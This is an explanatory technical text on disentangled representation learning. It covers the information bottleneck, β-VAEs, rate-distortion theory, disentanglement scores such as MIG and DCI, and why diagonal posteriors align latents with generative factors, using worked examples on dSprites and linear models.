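# Limiting the Information in a Learned Code to Recover Independent Generative Factors

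## Generative factors, codes and the idea of an information limit

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from unlabelled data, the separate quantities that produced the data. For example, a picture of a ball on a table can be redrawn from the ball's position, size and colour and the angle of the lamp. A computer stores the picture as thousands of pixel values, and no single pixel corresponds to any of those quantities. A program that recovered them from the pixels, without using labelled pictures, would have disentangled the data. Researchers want such programs mainly because people can read and check the recovered quantities. They also hope that a model that handles position and colour separately will cope better with combinations missing from its training data.

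Many methods for recovering independent generative factors train one network to compress each picture into a short code and another to reconstruct the picture from it, while limiting how much information the code can hold. The hope is that this limit will lead the model to encode the quantities that actually vary between pictures.

### The problem

The usual formal statement comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to unmix signals that an unknown function has mixed. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, start from a handful of generative factors s = (s₁, …, sₙ), also called sources, each of which varies independently of the others. An unknown function g turns the factors into an observation:

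x = g(s)

The model receives many examples of x, but not s or g. The usual tool is an autoencoder, which has an encoder that maps x to a code z and a decoder that rebuilds x from z. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt x is close to the original.

The model has recovered the factors if each latent matches one factor. The order of the latents does not matter, and neither does the scale, as long as the values can be converted back. For example, a latent may hold the square root of size, or size on a reversed scale. A latent that mixes factors does not count. If one latent holds s₁ + s₂ and another holds s₁ − s₂, the two together determine both factors, so a decoder can rebuild x perfectly, but neither latent matches a single factor. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence of recovery. Requiring the latents to be independent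 does not guarantee recovery either, because many different sets of independent latents can fit the same data.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what "disentangled" should mean. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find two definitions in use: that changing one latent should change only one factor, and that changing one factor should change only one latent. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, point out that a single normally distributed latent cannot accurately represent a circular quantity such as an angle, and they found models that stored an object's direction in several latents resembling its sine and cosine. Such a code meets the first definition, because each of those latents encodes only the direction, but not the second, because the direction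 is spread over several latents. Most people would call it a good code, which is a reason to care more that each latent carries information about only one factor than that each factor has only one latent.

### Entropy, information, capacity, rate and distortion

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a convenient running example. This test set contains 737,280 small images of a white shape on a black background, one for each combination of a few factors.

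**Entropy** measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log p, which equals log n when n values are equally likely. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The orientation of a dSprites shape has 40 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5.3 bits, or 3.7 nats. There are 737,280 equally likely images, so the entropy of a whole image is 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats. Describing an image by its factors therefore takes about 19.5 bits, while storing it as 64 × 64 black-or-white pixels takes 4,096 bits, about 200 times as many.

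**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). If a latent encodes only which half of the circle the orientation lies in, it narrows the 40 possible values to 20. This reduces the uncertainty from 5.3 bits to 4.3, so the latent carries 1 bit about orientation.

**Capacity** is the most information that a code can carry about an input. Five latents that can each take four values allow 4⁵ = 1,024 codes, a capacity of 10 bits. No encoder can fit 19.5 bits of information about an image into 10 bits. Noise also limits capacity. If a decoder can reliably tell apart only four levels of a noisy latent, that latent carries about 2 bits.

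**Rate** is the amount of information a code actually uses, and **distortion** is the error in rebuilding the data. The two trade off. Suppose a variable takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A 2-bit code can identify each value exactly, so the distortion is zero. A 1-bit code can separate low values from high ones. If the decoder outputs 1.5 for low and 3.5 for high, it is always off by 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With no code, the best output is always 2.5, and the average squared error rises to 1.25.

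For autoencoders whose decoder outputs probabilities, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, put both quantities on one scale. Their distortion D is the average negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true input. Their rate R is an average KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's distribution over codes for a given input with a single reference distribution that is the same for all inputs. They prove that

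H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

so the two measurable numbers bracket the information that nobody can compute directly. A model of dSprites with a distortion of 5.5 nats and a rate of 9 nats carries somewhere between 8 and 9 nats about each image. Rate can exceed the true information because the reference distribution may fit the codes badly, and the model then pays for bits that convey nothing.

### The information bottleneck

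Distortion has an awkward feature: someone has to choose how to measure it, and the choice decides what counts as important. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed naming a second variable Y that defines relevance. For a recording of speech, Y might be the transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave. The code Z should then keep what X reveals about Y and drop the rest. Their objective is to minimise

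I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

where β sets the exchange rate between brevity and relevance. At β = 0 every input gets the same code. As β grows, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

A code can be compressed heavily when it has a clear target. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) applied a neural version of the method to a classifier of photographs in 1,000 categories. A code of about 45 bits per photograph gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a code of over 10,000 bits. The category label itself contains at most 10 bits of information.

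Disentangling has no labels, so the thing to predict must be the input itself. Putting Y = X into the formula literally does not work. As *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes, the objective shrinks to (1 − β) I(Z;X), whose minimum is a full copy of the input when β is above 1 and an empty code when β is below 1. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* takes a slightly different route in an appendix. Give every training example a serial number i, and maximise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;i): keep information about the content, but pay for information about which example it was. Neither term is computable, so the derivation replaces each with a bound. A decoder's average log-probability for the original input stands in for the first, which makes it a reconstruction term. The rate stands in for the second. What remains is

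reconstruction − β × rate

which is the objective of a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the rate, known as a β-VAE.

A large β means a detailed code in the 1999 formula but a short one in a β-VAE. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) keeps the older convention and notes that its β is the inverse of the one in β-VAEs. From here on, β is the weight on the rate, as in a β-VAE.

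With perfectly flexible networks, the new objective is as trivial as the old one. A serial number identifies an image completely, and the two information terms look like the same quantity. Alemi and colleagues show that such networks could reach any point on the line D = H − R, where each extra nat of rate reduces distortion by exactly one nat. A β above 1 then drives the rate to zero, a β below 1 leads to copying, and at a β of exactly 1 every point on the line ties. Real networks fall short of the line and their best attainable curve bends, so a given β selects one point on the bend. That point depends heavily on the architecture. The same β can therefore give very different rates on two networks, so β does not measure information.

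Alemi and colleagues also built a toy case in which the tie does harm. One hidden binary factor, with a 70:30 split, produced noisy observations that carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A flexible model trained at β = 1 reproduced the data almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so its code held almost no information and mixed the two values of the factor together. They then trained the same model with a penalty for any departure from a rate of 0.5 nats. It reached 0.4999, and its codes fell into two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the data. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. This is the clearest evidence that the right amount of information can lead a model to learn the right code. It is also a very easy case, because a single factor has nothing to be entangled with and the experimenters took the figure of 0.5 from a generator they had written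 themselves.

### Factorial codes

Work linking short codes to independent parts predates these networks. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that a representation with independent elements lets a learner form associations with logical combinations of the elements as well as with single ones. In the same year Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, proposed looking for codes whose separate bits have the smallest total entropy. The entropies of a code's parts add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal when the parts are independent. A lossless code with independent parts is called a factorial code. Suppose two fair coin tosses are recorded as three bits: the first toss, the second toss, and whether they agree. This code uses 3 bits to store 2 bits of information, and any one of the three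 can be predicted from the other two. Dropping any one leaves a factorial code, even if the dropped bit is one of the tosses. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, trained networks to find such codes. Each unit of the code has a predictor that learns to guess the unit from the remaining units, while the unit learns to make the guess fail. Schmidhuber described methods that find factorial codes as a form of Occam's razor, since they look for codes with the fewest units.

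### Benchmark images

Checking whether a code has recovered the true generative factors requires knowing them, so researchers rely on images generated from a known list of factors. They use five datasets repeatedly. Matthey and colleagues built one of them, dSprites, as what they call a unit test, and Hsu and colleagues used the other four.

| Data set | Images | Content | Factors (number of values) | Entropy |
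|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | white shape on black | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 19.5 bits |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | simple solid in a coloured room | floor colour (10), wall colour (15), object colour (10), object scale (8), object shape (4), camera orientation (10) | 18.9 bits |
| MPI3D | 460,800 | real robot arm holding an object | object colour (4), shape (4) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm positions (40 each) | 18.8 bits |
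| Falcor3D | 233,280 | one scene under changing light and viewpoint | lighting intensity (5), lighting position (three factors, 6 each), camera position (three factors, 6 each) | 17.8 bits |
| Isaac3D | 737,280 | synthetic robot arm holding an object | nine, including object shape (3), arm position (8 and 5) and lighting direction (6) | 19.5 bits |

Each set contains exactly one image for every combination of factor values, so the factors are independent by construction. Few real data sets are like this. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit, where a banana shape makes yellow likely, so even a perfect "shape" latent carries information about colour. They argue that the standard scores fail in such cases. The benchmarks are also nearly free of noise, and their factors take a small number of discrete values. Hsu and colleagues concede that this may favour their method, which uses discrete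 codes. They also trained on every image and scored on 10,000 images drawn from the same set, so their results concern how well a model organises its training data.

### The scores

Most of the scores used to judge recovery start from a table with one row per latent and one column per factor. Each entry is the mutual information between that latent and that factor, divided by the entropy of the factor, so that 0 means the latent reveals nothing about the factor and 1 means it determines the factor completely. Here is an invented example:

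| | Position | Size | Colour | Largest ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

**InfoM**, for modularity, scores how far each latent is informative about only one factor. Hsu and colleagues divide the largest entry in each latent's row by the sum of the row, average over the latents, and rescale so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With n factors:

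InfoM = (average of largest ÷ sum − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

The average in the table is 0.75 and n is 3, so InfoM = (0.75 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.625. Latents that never change do not count.

**InfoC** measures compactness, the extent to which each factor is encoded in a single latent, by applying the same calculation to the columns. In the table, InfoC is 0.63. A model that uses more latents than there are factors cannot score perfectly on both InfoM and InfoC, and Hsu and colleagues prioritize InfoM.

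**InfoE**, for explicitness, measures how well a linear model can predict the factors from all the latents together. If guessing a ten-valued colour blind gives a log loss of 2.30 nats and the linear model reduces it to 0.46, that colour scores 0.8. InfoE is the average of these scores over the factors. A code can score high on InfoE and low on InfoM. On Shapes3D, Hsu and colleagues measured an InfoE of 0.98 and an InfoM of 0.41 for a plain autoencoder with no special limit on its code. Almost all the information about the factors was easy to extract, but it was spread across the latents.

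**The mutual information gap (MIG)** comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest latent's entry from the highest, then averages these gaps over the factors. In the table the gaps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so MIG is 0.43. Chen and colleagues chose a gap because it gives a low score to mixtures like the sum and difference described earlier, in which two latents carry equal information about the same factor. However, MIG can give a perfect score to a code that doesn't separate the factors. If one latent held the serial number of a dSprites image and the others were empty, MIG would be 1 because that latent alone would determine every factor, while InfoM would be 0.

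**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor and record how heavily it relies on each latent. They convert each latent's reliances into shares that add up to 1. The latent's D score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares, using the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. Shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 give a D of 0.49, while InfoM would give 0.625. D is the harsher score, so the two are not interchangeable, and a D of 0.5 is better than it looks. C applies the same formula to each factor's shares across the latents. For I, Eastwood and Williams used prediction error, where lower is better, but Hsu and colleagues report it so that higher is better.

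Despite their different names, D in DCI and InfoM both measure modularity, C and InfoC both measure compactness, and I and InfoE both measure explicitness. Hsu and colleagues found that D and InfoM ranked their models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.80). They also found that DCI scores computed with random forests, the predictor they used, vary considerably with the maximum depth allowed for the trees. InfoM is also sensitive to how it is computed, because mutual information is easy to calculate for a quantised code but hard to estimate for a continuous one, and Hsu and colleagues used a different estimator for each. Comparisons between models with quantised and continuous codes are safest when InfoM and D agree.

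### Brevity as a guide to the factors

Listing the factors of a dSprites image takes 19.5 bits, and no lossless code can average fewer. This is the intuition behind the approach, and *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) describes the true sources as "a neatly organized, highly compressed representation of the data". If the factors are the shortest description, a model with room for little more than 19.5 bits has no room for a wasteful code and may learn the factors.

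An image's serial number also takes 19.5 bits, but it is useless as a description. For the intuition to work, something has to make the factors easier to find than other codes of the same length. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that simplicity does this, because the simplest way to get from an orderly code to the images should be the true one or close to it. That seems plausible for a decoder network, which can generate an image of a heart far more easily from a position and an angle than from the serial number 402,117.

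## Limiting information with noise: the β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits the information in its code by adding random noise to every latent before the decoder reads it, and it learns how much noise to add to each. The β-VAE (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) is the same model with a larger penalty on information.

### The model step by step

For one image x, a training step runs as follows.

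1. The encoder network takes x and outputs two numbers for each latent j: a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.
2. For each latent, the program draws a random number εⱼ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ.
3. The decoder network takes z and outputs a probability distribution over images, for example a normal distribution centred on a rebuilt image.
4. The program computes the loss and adjusts both networks to reduce it:

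loss = −log p(x|z) + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image. The posterior, q(z|x), is the distribution that step 2 draws the code from. The prior, p(z), is a fixed reference distribution in which the latents are independent and each is standard normal. Averaged over the data, the first term is the distortion and the KL term is the rate. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

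Writing the sample as a mean plus scaled noise is known as the reparameterisation trick. It keeps the randomness in ε, so we can use ordinary calculus to work out how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss. This form restricts the encoder to normal posteriors in which the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others, called diagonal posteriors. Premkumar and Lucioni (2026) show in *The Diffusion Encoder* that the ideal posterior for a given decoder is generally not normal. They generated data by squaring a normal variable z and adding noise. A large x is then compatible with two values of z, one positive and one negative, which a single bell curve cannot represent. A VAE trained on these data ended up with a mostly linear decoder, because the decoder had adapted to what the encoder could express. Most explanations of why VAEs disentangle rely on a similar adaptation.

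Higgins and colleagues derived their loss by maximising the average log-probability of the image subject to KL < ε. The standard method for such problems replaces the limit with a penalty on each unit of KL, and β is the size of that penalty. They reasoned that a tight limit leads to an efficient code, and that a prior with independent latents should favour a code that separates independent factors. They could not calculate the best β, which depends on the data and the network. They used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. On the photographs, a VAE with β = 1 mixed the direction of the face with emotion, glasses and gender, while the β-VAE separated direction, emotion and hairstyle.

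They also reported large gains on their own score, but a model can get a perfect score without encoding every factor. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) trained a β-VAE that encoded position and scale in dSprites but not orientation, and it scored 100%.

### Each latent as a noisy channel

The KL term has a simple formula for a single latent:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The KL divergence is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the latent is then pure noise regardless of the image. When μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 2.31 nats.

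*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder transmits μ, and the decoder receives μ plus noise with variance σ². More information gets through if the means for different images are further apart or if the noise is smaller, and the formula penalizes both, through μ² and −ln σ². Without the μ² term, the encoder could multiply every mean by a thousand, making the noise negligible without increasing the penalty.

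Suppose the means are normally distributed across the data with variance 1 − σ², so that the noisy latent has variance 1. The latent then carries ½ ln(1/σ²) nats. This is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, when the noise has σ = 0.5, and 2.30 nats when σ = 0.1, as much as ten perfectly distinguishable levels would carry.

In this case the average KL equals the information exactly. In general it is larger. Write q(z) for the distribution of codes over the whole data set. For any image and code,

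log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

and averaging both sides gives

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The rate is therefore the information the code carries plus a penalty for any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. An encoder that outputs μ = 1 and σ = 1 for every image transmits no information, yet its rate is 0.5 nats, all from the mismatch penalty. Raising β increases the weight on both terms.

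### A worked example

Suppose each data point consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and variances 16 and 4. The decoder is linear and its output noise has a fixed variance of 1, so the distortion is half the squared error plus a constant. How much information should the code carry about each number?

A single latent, z = ax + noise, encodes one component x with variance v. The noise has variance σ², and the decoder outputs wz.

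- **Scale.** Enlarging z and shrinking w to compensate leaves the reconstruction and the information unchanged, so the best scale is the one with no mismatch, where z has variance 1. This means a²v + σ² = 1, and the average KL is ½ ln(1/σ²).
- **Error.** The best linear guess of x from z uses w = av. It leaves an average squared error of v − a²v², which equals vσ².
- **Loss.** Up to a constant, the loss is ½vσ² + ½β ln(1/σ²). Its derivative with respect to σ² is ½v − ½β/σ², which is zero at σ² = β/v.
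- **Rate.** Substituting this noise level into ½ ln(1/σ²) gives a rate of ½ ln(v/β).

If v is below β, the formula gives a noise variance above 1, which is impossible when z has variance 1. The loss then keeps falling as the noise increases, until the latent is pure noise and the rate is zero.

| β | Rate, variance 16 (nats) | Rate, variance 4 (nats) | Squared error, variance 16 | Squared error, variance 4 |
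|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Every component that carries information ends up with a squared error of β, and components with variance less than β carry none. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution for any number of dimensions.

The example also helps explain why a β of 250 need not be extreme. In an image, v is the variance along a direction in pixel space, so it adds up over all the pixels that a factor changes. If a factor changes 1,000 pixels together, each with a variance of 0.3, its v is 300. A factor that changes only a few pixels can fall below the threshold even if people find it important.

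The example depends on the fixed noise variance. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, point out that for decoders with normally distributed outputs, changing β has the same effect on training as changing the output noise. With an output noise variance of s², the threshold in the example would be βs² instead of β. If the model learns a separate noise variance for each component, the example no longer holds. The distortion becomes half the logarithm of the squared error, so each unit of rate lowers the distortion by one unit, as in perfectly flexible networks, and any β above 1 removes all the information. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, prove this for linear models in general.

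### When the axes matter

If both components have a variance of 16, each gets 1.39 nats at β = 1. Replacing the two axes with any other perpendicular pair, such as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, gives the same rates, errors and loss, because the new coordinates also have variance 16 and are uncorrelated. The objective therefore doesn't favor the original components. For a linear model, this remains true even if the components are not normally distributed, because the loss depends only on variances and covariances.

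Unequal variances break the tie. Suppose the variances are again 16 and 4, with β = 1, and we rotate the latents by 45° and the decoder to match. The means can be rotated, but the best noise cannot. It has variance 1/16 along one original axis and 1/4 along the other, so after the rotation it would have to be correlated across the two latents, which a diagonal posterior rules out. The best remaining choice is a variance of 0.1 in both. The total squared error rises from 2.00 to 2.11 and the rate from 2.08 to 2.25 nats, so the loss increases by 0.22. This penalty aligns the latents with the original axes. It nearly vanishes when the variances are close, falling to 0.0005 nats for variances of 16 and 15.

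Lucas and colleagues prove in general that, at the best solution of a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior, the columns of the decoder are the principal components of the data, provided the components' variances all differ. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, second most and so on, and finding them is called principal component analysis (PCA). Without the diagonal restriction, the same model finds only the space that the components span, because any rotation within that space is equally good.

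In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) show that rotating the latents leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged, and they conclude that β mainly controls how much the posteriors of different images overlap. The objective is unchanged if the encoder's noise can rotate too, but a diagonal posterior usually prevents this.

### From the linear case to images

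Burgess and colleagues give a two-part informal argument for why the latents of a β-VAE line up with the factors of real images. One part concerns overlap between codes. Lowering the KL means widening the posteriors or moving their means closer together. Both make the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits another image better. These mix-ups add the least reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so training places similar images close together in the code. Burgess and colleagues trained models on pictures of a blob at varying positions on a black canvas. With β = 1, the model spread the two position factors over four latents, and small steps in a latent sometimes made the blob jump. With β = 150, it used two latents and the blob moved smoothly.

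Overlap explains why the code is smooth but, as Burgess and colleagues acknowledge, not the choice of axes, since a smooth map remains smooth when rotated. To explain the axes, they rely on factors contributing unequally to reconstruction. A model limited to a few nats gains most by using them for position, because drawing a sprite a few pixels from its true place makes almost every affected pixel wrong. Once position is precise enough, another nat helps more if used for size. The model should then give different factors different amounts of capacity, and with a diagonal posterior it can do so efficiently only by giving them different latents.

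To test the order in which factors are encoded, they trained a decoder on the true dSprites factors, each with its own learned scale and noise, while raising the permitted rate from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the reconstructed images reproduced only position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and orientation by 23.8.

The factors of a dSprites image contain only 13.5 nats of information, so at least 10 nats of the 23.8-nat rate in this experiment must have been mismatch with the prior. Shape, for example, can add to this mismatch. It has three values and can never convey more than 1.1 nats, but once the noise is small, halving it again adds about 0.69 nats to the rate and almost no information. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how many factors a code has captured.

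Horizontal and vertical position, the two factors that the model encodes first, always received equal shares. As with the tie in the linear example, unequal contributions therefore cannot explain why one latent should encode horizontal position and another vertical.

### Perpendicular effects

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, turned the role of the diagonal posterior into a mathematical argument. Near any given image, a small change in latent j changes the output along some direction cⱼ in pixel space. The longer cⱼ is, the more that latent influences the picture. Small noise in the latents adds approximately

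σ₁²|c₁|² + σ₂²|c₂|² + …

to the squared error. When the noise is small, the rate depends on the noise only through the product σ₁²σ₂²…, so a fixed rate fixes that product. The sum is then smallest when all its terms are equal, which means that influential latents get less noise. Its minimum depends only on the product of the lengths |c₁||c₂|….

Rotating the latents changes the lengths of c₁, c₂ and so on, but not the volume of the box with these edges. The product of the lengths is at least the volume, and equals it only when the edges are perpendicular. The noise therefore does the least damage when different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two latents whose edges have squared lengths 50 and 3. At a fixed rate, the smallest possible damage is 24.5, in units that depend on the rate. After a 45° rotation, the squared lengths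 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible damage rises to 52.4.

They then compared models with and without a diagonal posterior. Their disentanglement score is a variant of MIG, and they measured how far each decoder was from having perpendicular effects. On dSprites:

| Model | Disentanglement (higher is better) | Distance from perpendicular (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
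| VAE (β = 1) | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with unrestricted normal posterior | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the benefit of the β-VAE, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the absolute scores are low, and the β-VAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. The proof covers a slightly altered objective and assumes that every latent is either nearly noise-free or switched off. Rolínek and colleagues found that their approximation to the KL term held for over 90% of training in every model they checked. The approximation should be least accurate when β is large, because the latents that remain in use are noisy. In the worked example, the one active latent at β = 4 has a noise variance of 0.25.

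Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the approximation with an exact identity. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the directions cⱼ, let H hold the decoder's second derivatives, and let s² be the output noise variance. For the best normal posterior,

(posterior covariance)⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) × average of [JᵀJ − (x − decoder output)ᵀH]

where the average runs over the noise in the code. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the latents have perpendicular effects, so a diagonal posterior does favour them. It favours them only on average, however, and mixed with a second term that depends on the decoder's curvature. Allen takes this as a reason why disentangling is unreliable in practice. The identity also suggests why a larger β helps: it widens the posteriors, so the average covers more of the code space and the posteriors of different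 images constrain the same regions. Allen trained VAEs on dSprites, with five runs per setting. With diagonal posteriors, MIG broadly rose with β. With unrestricted posteriors it showed no clear trend.

Allen's other correction is that perpendicular effects are not enough, because the strength of each latent's effect must also not depend on the other latents. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) give an example in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. The position of a ball on a field can be encoded as horizontal and vertical coordinates, or as distance and direction from the centre. Both pairs have perpendicular effects everywhere. But a small change of direction moves the ball further when it is far from the centre, so the strength of the direction latent's effect depends on the distance latent, and the second pair does not meet Allen's condition.

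### The total-correlation view

Another school holds that the important part of the KL term is the demand for independent latents, and that limiting information is a side effect. Its starting point is a finer decomposition by Chen and colleagues, which splits the mismatch with the prior in two:

average KL = I(x;z) + TC + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

TC stands for total correlation, the KL divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the product of the latents' individual distributions. It is zero when the latents are independent and 0.83 nats for two normally distributed latents with a correlation of 0.9. The last term measures how far each latent's individual distribution is from a standard normal.

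On this view, a large β helps because it penalises total correlation more heavily, but it does harm because it also penalises information more heavily. Kim and Mnih argue that penalising information more than a VAE already does may be neither necessary nor desirable. They and Chen and colleagues therefore increased only the penalty on total correlation and left the other terms at their ordinary weight. Chen and colleagues' model, the β-TCVAE, estimates total correlation from each batch of training images. For their model, FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih trained an additional network to tell real codes from codes whose latents had been shuffled between images, and estimated total correlation from how well it did so.

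If this view is right, a code can become more disentangled without losing capacity. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, high values of β hurt the β-VAE because its latents lost too much information, while the β-TCVAE kept scoring higher. Removing the penalty on information made no significant difference. Kim and Mnih's method also disentangled better than a β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality.

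However, total correlation cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and Mnih point out that a code that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero, so penalizing total correlation is useful only if another term keeps information in the code. They also cite an autoencoder whose designers removed the penalty on information and then found it crucial to add noise to the encoder's input, which suggests to them that some limit on information is essential.

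The linear example gives a further reason for doubt. Rotating the latents by 45° raised the loss by 0.22 nats, but the total correlation of the rotated code is only 0.005 nats. The rest of the increase comes from the rotated code carrying more information while reconstructing less accurately.

Simon and colleagues offer the most direct test. They note that normalising flows, invertible networks that convert data into independent normal variables, face the same charge for total correlation as VAEs but do not generally disentangle. They then took a β-VAE and replaced only its diagonal posterior with a flexible one built from a flow. The better fit to the prior should have helped if independence were what mattered. These are averages over ten seeds, with D from DCI:

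| Model | dSprites D | dSprites MIG | Shapes3D D | Shapes3D MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| β-VAE with flexible posterior | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Removing the diagonal posterior lowered every score. On Shapes3D, the drop in D is more than twice the gain from penalising total correlation, and that gain is small compared with the standard deviation across seeds (0.30 for both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE). On dSprites, the drop and the gain are similar in size.

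Simon and colleagues argue that two pressures act together in a VAE: the prior favours independent latents, and the diagonal posterior favours perpendicular effects. They do not think disentangling requires independent factors in general. They prove that the data determine factors with perpendicular effects, up to order and scale, even when the factors are correlated, provided that every combination of their values can occur and some technical conditions hold. A sprite's position shows how the two pressures work together. Horizontal and vertical position contribute equally to reconstruction, so the PCA-like argument does not fix the orientation of their axes. But the positions fill a square, so at the far end of one diagonal there is almost no room to move along the other, and latents that follow the diagonals are not independent. Their total correlation is 1 − ln 2, or 0.31 nats, before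 any noise is added, and the KL term penalises it.

A flexible encoder could avoid this penalty by stretching each coordinate until it was normally distributed and then rotating the axes, which would bring the total correlation back to zero. But because of the stretching, the rotated latents would no longer move the sprite in perpendicular directions, and the objective penalises that when the posterior is diagonal.

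A flexible posterior and a diagonal one can encode different amounts of information under the same β, which may explain some of the drop in Simon and colleagues' comparison. Holding both models to the same number of nats would show whether it does.

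## Raising the limit during training

A β-VAE offers no direct way to set the KL term to a given number of nats. Burgess and colleagues replaced the weight on that term with a target for its value and raised the target during training. They hoped the model would gradually encode new factors while keeping the ones it had already separated.

### A target for the rate

Training maximises

reconstruction − γ × |KL − C|

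where C is the target rate in nats and γ is the price of missing it. When the rate is above C, this is the β-VAE objective with β = γ, apart from a constant. When the rate is below C, the sign of the KL term flips and the model gains by using more nats. Burgess and colleagues set γ to 1000, so a miss of 0.1 nats costs as much as 100 nats of distortion, and the rate stays close to C. Alemi and colleagues had held their toy model at 0.5 nats with a similar penalty, but their target never moved.

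On dSprites, C rose linearly from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it rose to 50 nats. Burgess and colleagues wanted the final value to be large enough for good reconstructions. Since 25 nats is nearly twice the information in a dSprites image, much of it must come from mismatch with the prior. In *DEFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tracked C and the information in the code on dSprites and found that the gap between them widened during training.

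### The order in which capacity is spent

In the earlier example of two independent components with variances 16 and 4, holding the rate at C gives the same solution as some β-VAE, and a higher C corresponds to a lower β. The component with variance 16 receives all of the rate until C reaches 0.69 nats. After that, the two latents share any additional rate equally. Raising C during training should therefore activate the latents one after another, though the rate of the earlier ones keeps growing.

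Burgess and colleagues' experiment with the true dSprites factors followed this pattern. Below 5 nats, only the two position factors had a KL above zero. The KL of scale began to rise at about 6 nats, followed by that of shape and finally that of orientation.

The order in which the model learns factors depends on the images as well as the factors. In *Disentangling Action Sequences*, Wu and Wang (2020) made sets of images in which a small rectangle moved along a horizontal line. The KL was highest when the rectangle moved furthest and its long side was perpendicular to its path, so that each step changed more pixels.

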